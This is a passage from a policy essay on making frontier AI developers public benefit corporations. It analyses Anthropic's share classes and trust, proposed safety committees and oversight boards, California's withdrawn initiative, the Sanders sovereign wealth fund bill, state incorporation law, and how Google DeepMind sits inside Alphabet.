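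In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, finds it less bold than Anthropic's legal position would allow. He writes that the company tries to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He reports that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models on its own because it thinks the whole industry would have to take part. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

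If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's prospectus counts against one of the better arguments for a mandate, that the form lets directors be candid about putting the public first. It reassured investors even though Anthropic had that legal protection and its founders were about to receive a majority of the votes, which gave it less reason to do so than almost any other company. But a prospectus is a sales document as well as a legal one, and a company that describes its mission cautiously when selling shares might still act on it later. Saying little about the mission's cost could also be risky, because investors who lost money from a delay would complain that they hadn't been warned.

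### The founders' share and the trust

Anthropic has said that the PBC form is not enough. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors balance public interests against stockholders' returns, but does not make them accountable to the public or give them incentives to serve it. Anthropic therefore added other arrangements, which now depend on five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
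|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The seven founders, through one share in a joint company | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
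| T | The trust, through one share | Elects the trust's directors | No |

The founders' Class F share gives them control without requiring them to keep large stakes in Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg points out that they would keep a say in the controlling vote even if they gave away 98%. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's vote follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

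This protects a chief executive from impatient investors, whether the executive is cautious or reckless. It also has little to do with being a PBC. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, an ordinary corporation, in a similar way.

The trust is more unusual. According to the filing's cover, it "generally" elects and removes a majority of the directors. However, it needs the consent of the founders' likely allies on a board committee to appoint or remove the director in the seventh seat. If the trustees and the founders disagreed about a dangerous model, the trustees could not replace a majority of the board without the founders' cooperation.

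Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. One of the five seats was empty in late October. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks chosen for good governance rather than AI safety. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

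Critics have long asked who could overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written before the listing, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who drafted the trust had described this rule as a failsafe to protect stockholders from the trustees. The Future of Life Institute adds that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board.

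The terms of the public offering seem to have moved the power to overrule the trust to people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, presumably by voting their Class E stock. Public investors could not do it alone because they can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, which gives some protection against shareholders who care only about profit. But Anthropic's employees often own shares too, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, whereas Anthropic's might be able to help overrule the trustees by voting.

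Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its real test may be years away. A law requiring only the PBC form would not create a similar trust at other developers. Alphabet's and Meta's directors would have a new duty to weigh the public's interests, but the same shareholders would still elect them.

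## Stricter versions of the mandate, and whom they could reach

Christopher Marquis, a professor of management at the University of Cambridge, describes AI companies' use of PBC status as "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". He wants to keep the form, however, and his July 2025 article in Basis Point Insight explains how state legislators could strengthen it. One of his examples of a PBC that ignored the public was xAI, which had given up its benefit status 14 months earlier, though this was not yet publicly known.

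### Measurable goals and an officer who can stop a launch

Marquis wants the law to require PBCs to write specific, measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents. An AI developer might promise to make its models safer, reduce bias in their answers or cut the emissions from training them. Managers' performance reviews, bonuses and promotions would depend on the results. He would also put experts in AI safety and ethics on the board. A chief ethics officer would report directly to the board and could halt or change product plans.

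Measurable goals would make a PBC's mission less vague and easier to enforce. A shareholder could point to a missed target in the charter, and a judge would not have to weigh safety against profit. But the company would choose its own targets. Emissions are much easier to measure than the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and managers whose bonuses depend on the results would prefer targets they can measure. Legislators could set the targets themselves, but then they would be writing an ordinary safety regulation, which could apply to any kind of company.

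The ethics officer would help because the balancing duty binds directors, while executives often decide on releases and a lawsuit usually comes too late to stop one. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, the officer could stop the launch. European Union law creates a similar power over medicines by requiring each manufacturer to have a "qualified person" who certifies every batch before sale and can face penalties for certifying a bad one. But that person checks each batch against an agreed specification, and none exists for frontier models. The officer's power would also depend on who could fire them. If the chief executive could, few officers would repeatedly block important launches.

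Marquis's rules would work better as part of a mandate than alone, because a developer could not then escape them by giving up PBC status.

### A safety committee or a second board

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, would rather reform ordinary boards than experiment with new structures. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not protected them from common boardroom conflicts. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the months after its board fired and rehired Sam Altman, including the team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May 2024. Fan and Nguyen take these departures as a sign that nonprofit control was not working.

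Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require an AI Safety Committee on the board of every AI startup. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. The committee would monitor the risks of the company's models, recommend safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. They model it on the committees that oversee accounts, pay and nominations at listed companies. They admit it would cost startups money, but think the danger justifies the expense.

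A committee like this would mainly make directors better informed. Delaware's safe harbor protects only informed decisions, but a board can inform itself from papers written by the executives who want to launch. Committee members could question the safety team directly. Any warnings would also leave a record that might help a shareholder in court. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, largely because the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety.

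However, the committee could only make recommendations, so a board could listen to its objections and release the model anyway. The safety committee that attorneys general required at OpenAI, by contrast, can halt a release. The same shareholders or founders would also still choose the directors who sat on the committee. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of willing experts. That should be easy in a field where most people know each other, but for the same reason it might be hard to find experts who are independent of the companies they would oversee. The proposal also covers only startups, so it would need wider wording to reach Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

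Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and proposes a new type of company in Delaware law, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". It would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, each with its own powers, and would have to pass "development gates", or checkpoints, as it built its systems. Carter thinks voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's trust cannot withstand the commercial pressures of AI development.

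The balancing duty does not require a board to consider safety at any particular time. By the time a model is finished, the company has already spent the money to build it, and customers may be waiting. A gate before a large training run would require the board to decide whether to proceed while stopping would still cost fairly little. It would also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases.

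Carter adapts the two boards from Germany, where a supervisory board appoints the managers and can dismiss them, and nobody may sit on both boards. Employees elect up to half of the supervisory board at large companies. This system did not stop Volkswagen from rigging diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Technical experts might have noticed the cheating sooner than the owners, politicians and labor representatives on Volkswagen's supervisory board, but only if the company's engineers had shown them honest results.

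Much would depend on who appointed the technical board. If shareholders chose both boards, investors could press both for an early release. If a public body chose the technical board, the company would in effect have a regulator inside it.

### A compulsory purpose trust

Legislators could also require developers to combine the benefit corporation with a purpose trust, a combination Andrew Kassoy wanted. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no such people, so the law or the trust's terms usually have to give someone else the right to enforce it. Since 2022, a purpose trust has held all of Patagonia's voting shares, about 2% of the company's stock, and a nonprofit has held the rest of the stock.

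A compulsory version might give each developer's trust a special share that paid no dividends but elected most of the directors. Shareholders could then no longer replace a board for putting the public first, which a duty to balance interests cannot prevent. This would fit the view of Roberto Tallarita of Harvard, reported by Board Agenda, that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". But he expects creative structures to struggle against the profit motive. A trust would have to withstand the kind of revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, when employees and Microsoft prevailed over directors whom no shareholder could remove.

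Patagonia's owners gave their shares away, whereas a mandate would take votes from people who had paid for them. Investors often pay extra for control, so they would probably argue that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation under the US Constitution. A trust that could veto dangerous releases but not choose most directors would take less from investors, but it would also have less power over a chief executive who wanted to evade the veto.

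Legislators would also have to decide who chooses the trustees. Founders might pick loyal friends, and trustees who pick their own successors would answer to nobody. Anthropic's trust raises these problems too, although its founders created it voluntarily.

### California's withdrawn initiative

Two recent proposals would have made the government responsible for enforcement. One, California initiative 25-0033, would have put some AI companies under a state commission. Its author, Alexander Oldham, needed 546,651 signatures by August 3, 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Hackeling's *Initiative* (2026), an official notice to county clerks, records that he withdrew it on February 26, three weeks after the state cleared it for circulation. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports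 that Oldham, who had no political campaign experience, blamed intimidation by OpenAI.

The measure would have given the commission more power over a company's mission than any court has used. Each company would have submitted a plan for keeping its promises to the public, and the commission would have decided whether to approve it. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission would also have held an annual public competition for better ideas and compared the companies' plans with the entries. The commission could have issued emergency orders. Executives could have faced penalties of up to $10 million per violation, and up to five years in prison for willfully expanding a system's capabilities without the commission's approval.

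A broad group of individuals could also have sued for damages. Delaware's PBC law gives no such right to people outside the company, so this would have filled one of the largest gaps in that law's enforcement.

But the measure would have applied these powers to the wrong companies. The California Attorney General's official summary, *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), leaves out PBCs incorporated in Delaware if read literally. It might also leave out every company with shareholders, because a "public benefit corporation" in California law is a kind of nonprofit. On the Legislative Analyst's looser reading, the measure would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a strong reason to stop being PBCs.

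Oldham had also drafted a companion measure, which he abandoned at the same time. It covered large companies that develop or control advanced AI, whatever their legal form, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies*. These companies would have had to notify a commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, but would not have needed its approval. The commission could have limited the expansion if it found a company's safety plan inadequate. The stricter rule would therefore have applied only to companies that had promised to serve the public. It makes some sense to hold companies to their promises, but a developer could have avoided the stricter rule by not promising to serve the public.

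### Public directors under the Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would make AI companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the federal government half of each company. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no action after the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee that day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

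A new commission would vote the government's shares to elect as many directors as possible. These directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even at shareholders' expense. The bill expressly overrides the company's charter and state law on directors' duties, including a PBC's balancing duty. Advancing the goals would not be grounds for suing the public directors or for challenging a board decision that followed these rules.

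The government's votes would matter more than this new duty. A PBC's directors are already allowed to delay a model to protect people outside the company, but shareholders can replace them for doing so. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the government would be the largest shareholder and would want such directors on the board. If it received half of every class of shares at SpaceX, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from about 84% to 42%, and he would need the support of every other private shareholder to tie with the government.

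Read literally, the bill would also give the government half of the special class of Anthropic stock that elects the trust's directors. That class has only one share, so the company would have to issue a second one to the government. The trust and the commission could then block each other's candidates.

### Objections to strong duties

The bill does not rank the five goals, so they have the same defect as the balancing duty. Delaying a release by three months might improve public safety but hurt financial solvency, and a public director worried about jobs could oppose a safe model. Legal immunity would probably protect public directors whatever they chose. The bill would therefore replace directors who have wide discretion with others who have at least as much. Supporters can reply that the commission could remove a public director whose judgment it disliked, whereas nobody represents the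 public when a PBC's board weighs its duties. That is an improvement, provided the commission can be trusted.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, predicts that government officials would use their board seats to advance political agendas. It also warns that developers would use their connections to keep out new competitors and win government contracts. Other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation, especially at AI developers, because the government is also a customer. In February 2026, the Department of Defense made demands of OpenAI and Anthropic that the government could have pressed through their boards if it had held half the votes at each company.

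The bill includes some protections against political control. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, they would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. But one party could still hold a majority of the seats, and the Supreme Court has weakened limits on the president's power to remove officials in recent years.

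Private guardians, such as trustees and safety experts, raise a similar problem. They might be wise, but the public does not elect them and they lose nothing if they are wrong. Sanders argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, that billionaires must not decide the future of AI behind closed doors. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls only the guardians unaccountable, because the public does not elect Musk or Anthropic's founders either. A law could also let an attorney general sue guardians who neglected their purpose.

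Guardians also need both independence and expertise, which are hard to combine. Sanders would exclude anyone who had worked for a covered AI company in the previous two years, and would bar commissioners from working for such a company for five years after leaving the commission. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest, but they would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

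American Action Forum also worries that public directors at competing companies would act together because they would share the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. For people concerned about safety, the prohibition may be a bigger problem than the coordination. Developers hurry partly because they expect rivals to hurry. A commission with votes at all of them could slow the race by asking each to run the same tests before a release, but the bill appears to forbid that kind of agreement.

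The last major objection is that strong duties make it more expensive to raise money. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett says in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that OpenAI found it difficult to raise capital and pay staff in shares as a nonprofit. Public directors who could sacrifice profit would also worry investors.

The Sanders bill would add a much larger cost. Whenever a company sold new shares or gave them to staff, it would have to give the government the same number for free. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion raises $10 billion from an investor who insists on receiving shares worth $10 billion. The government also receives $10 billion in shares. Because it already owns half of the company, half of that value comes out of its own stake, and the existing private shareholders lose the other $5 billion.

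Congress could avoid that cost by giving the government board seats or a veto, but not half of the company. American Action Forum notes that the Trump administration obtained a "golden share," which carries vetoes over certain decisions, when Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel. Investors would still dislike a veto, but it would apply equally to all American developers, though not to foreign ones. Some supporters of a mandate would welcome more expensive capital because they think developers are spending and building too fast. Others hope that AI will cure diseases soon and would see the resulting delay as a serious loss.

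### Delaware and the companies that can leave

Delaware could impose new duties on its existing corporations. Its corporation statute, like most states', reserves the power to amend the rules that apply to them. States began reserving this power after the US Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that Dartmouth College's charter was a contract New Hampshire could not alter. An amendment would need a two-thirds vote in each house of Delaware's legislature. It could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, all incorporated there, but not Microsoft, a Washington corporation, or SpaceX, a Texas one.

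A company that disliked the new duty could reincorporate in another state without moving its offices or staff. Since 2022 a Delaware corporation has generally needed only the approval of its board and a majority of its voting shares to do this. In 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court considered TripAdvisor's plan to reincorporate in Nevada, where directors are harder to sue. It held that courts should defer to the board's decision, at least when the move is not an attempt to escape a particular lawsuit.

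Tesla, for example, used this freedom in 2024 to reincorporate in Texas after a Delaware judge canceled Musk's pay package. The next year Delaware's legislature made it harder to sue controlling shareholders, largely to discourage other companies from leaving. Delaware depends on incorporation taxes and fees for a large part of its budget, so it is unlikely to impose an unpopular duty on some of the world's most valuable companies.

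Delaware could make leaving harder, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. But a new developer could avoid that rule by incorporating in Nevada or Texas. Carter's Artificial Intelligence Corporation has the same problem if only Delaware adopts it.

### Why California cannot easily rewrite directors' duties

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, but the internal affairs doctrine prevents the state from directly giving their directors a new duty. Under this rule, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders. Without it, a board might owe conflicting duties in the different states where the company did business.

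California has tested the limits of the doctrine before. One of its statutes gives shareholders of an out-of-state company the voting rights set by California law if the company does most of its business in California and its shareholders are mostly Californian. Companies listed on the major exchanges are exempt. In 2005 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to a Delaware corporation. In 2018 California required listed companies with headquarters in the state to have women on their boards, wherever they were incorporated. A state judge struck down that law in 2022 for violating California's guarantee of equal treatment, so the case did not settle how far the state can regulate the boards of out-of-state companies.

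The doctrine does not stop California from regulating what companies do in the state. California could forbid developers to offer Californians a model that had not passed certain tests, and that rule would apply to both a Delaware PBC and a Texas corporation. Initiative 25-0033 would have required approval for more capable systems, which mainly concerns a company's conduct, but its commission would also have overseen some of a company's governance practices and large transactions. A Delaware corporation would have had a stronger case against that oversight than against the approval requirement. The companion measure avoided part of the problem by basing coverage on activity in California and on serving users there, as Oldham proposed in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*.

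Conduct rules face federal opposition. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order under which the federal government would challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state's law, but defending it in court takes time and money.

### What Congress could do

Congress could override both the internal affairs doctrine and a company's choice of where to incorporate. In 1819 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to create a national bank, and Congress has chartered other corporations since. Its power over interstate commerce would probably let it require federal charters for developers that sell AI across the country, as Senator Warren's bill would.

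A federal charter may not be necessary. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress required listed companies to have independent audit committees but let them keep their state charters. It could similarly require listed developers to have safety committees. This would cover Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic, but not OpenAI until it listed. To cover unlisted companies too, the requirement would have to depend on something other than listing.

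Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest using annual spending on AI research or computing to decide which companies to regulate. They want regulation to focus on large developers, of which they count five to ten in the United States, because thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model soon go out of date. In 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at programming and mathematics but probably used too little computing power in training to count as a frontier model under a California bill of that year. A spending trigger would suit a PBC mandate well, and it would also cover a new developer that was training powerful models but had little revenue, which Warren's threshold would not.

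A developer could still try to move abroad. The Sanders bill would often treat a foreign company that took over an American developer as American for tax purposes, for instance if the developer's former shareholders held more than half of the foreign company. The company would then still owe the government its shares. But the bill exempts a group with substantial business in its new home country, so a developer with large offices in London might qualify. No version of the mandate would put a duty on the directors of a Chinese developer.

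### A laboratory inside a conglomerate

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also runs a search engine, a video site and a fleet of self-driving taxis. A mandate could treat DeepMind in three ways.

| Approach | Who would choose the directors with the duty | What the duty would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bind only the laboratory | Alphabet | Decisions by the laboratory's own board |
| Bind Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its two founders | Every Alphabet business |
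| Separate the laboratory from Alphabet | The new company's shareholders | AI |

If the public benefit duty bound only Google DeepMind, Alphabet could replace the laboratory's directors at will. Alphabet would also control the laboratory's budget and computing power, and would probably be the only shareholder able to sue to enforce the duty. The duty would not apply to Google's product managers, who might make the final decision to put a model into the search engine. Google formed the laboratory in 2023 by merging its own research team with DeepMind, a British company it had bought in 2014, so a law might first have to require Alphabet to put its model development into a single American company.

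Applying the mandate to Alphabet would reach the people who control the money. But its board would then also have to consider the public in decisions about advertising, videos and taxis. Drivers, advertisers and video makers would all be among the people the company materially affects. A law meant to make AI safer would change the governance of many businesses that have little to do with frontier models. Directors could also cite benefits in one business to justify risks in another.

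The Sanders bill would give AI companies 90 days to stop sharing a corporate group or directors with any other business. This would make it clear whose decisions the duty covered, although it would be very hard to separate Google's models from its search engine so quickly. Separation could also make it harder for the laboratory to be cautious. Alphabet can pay for a delay out of its advertising profits, whereas a separate laboratory would depend on outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

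Lawmakers could instead leave Google DeepMind inside Alphabet but make its board harder for Alphabet to control. Since 2019, Britain's largest banks have had to keep everyday banking in a separate company with its own independent directors, so that losses elsewhere in the group do not endanger customers' deposits. A similar rule could give independent directors at Google DeepMind a veto over any release, including one by another part of Google, and bar Alphabet from dismissing them for using it. Alphabet would still decide how much money and computing power the laboratory got, and could move researchers to another division if the directors used the veto too often.
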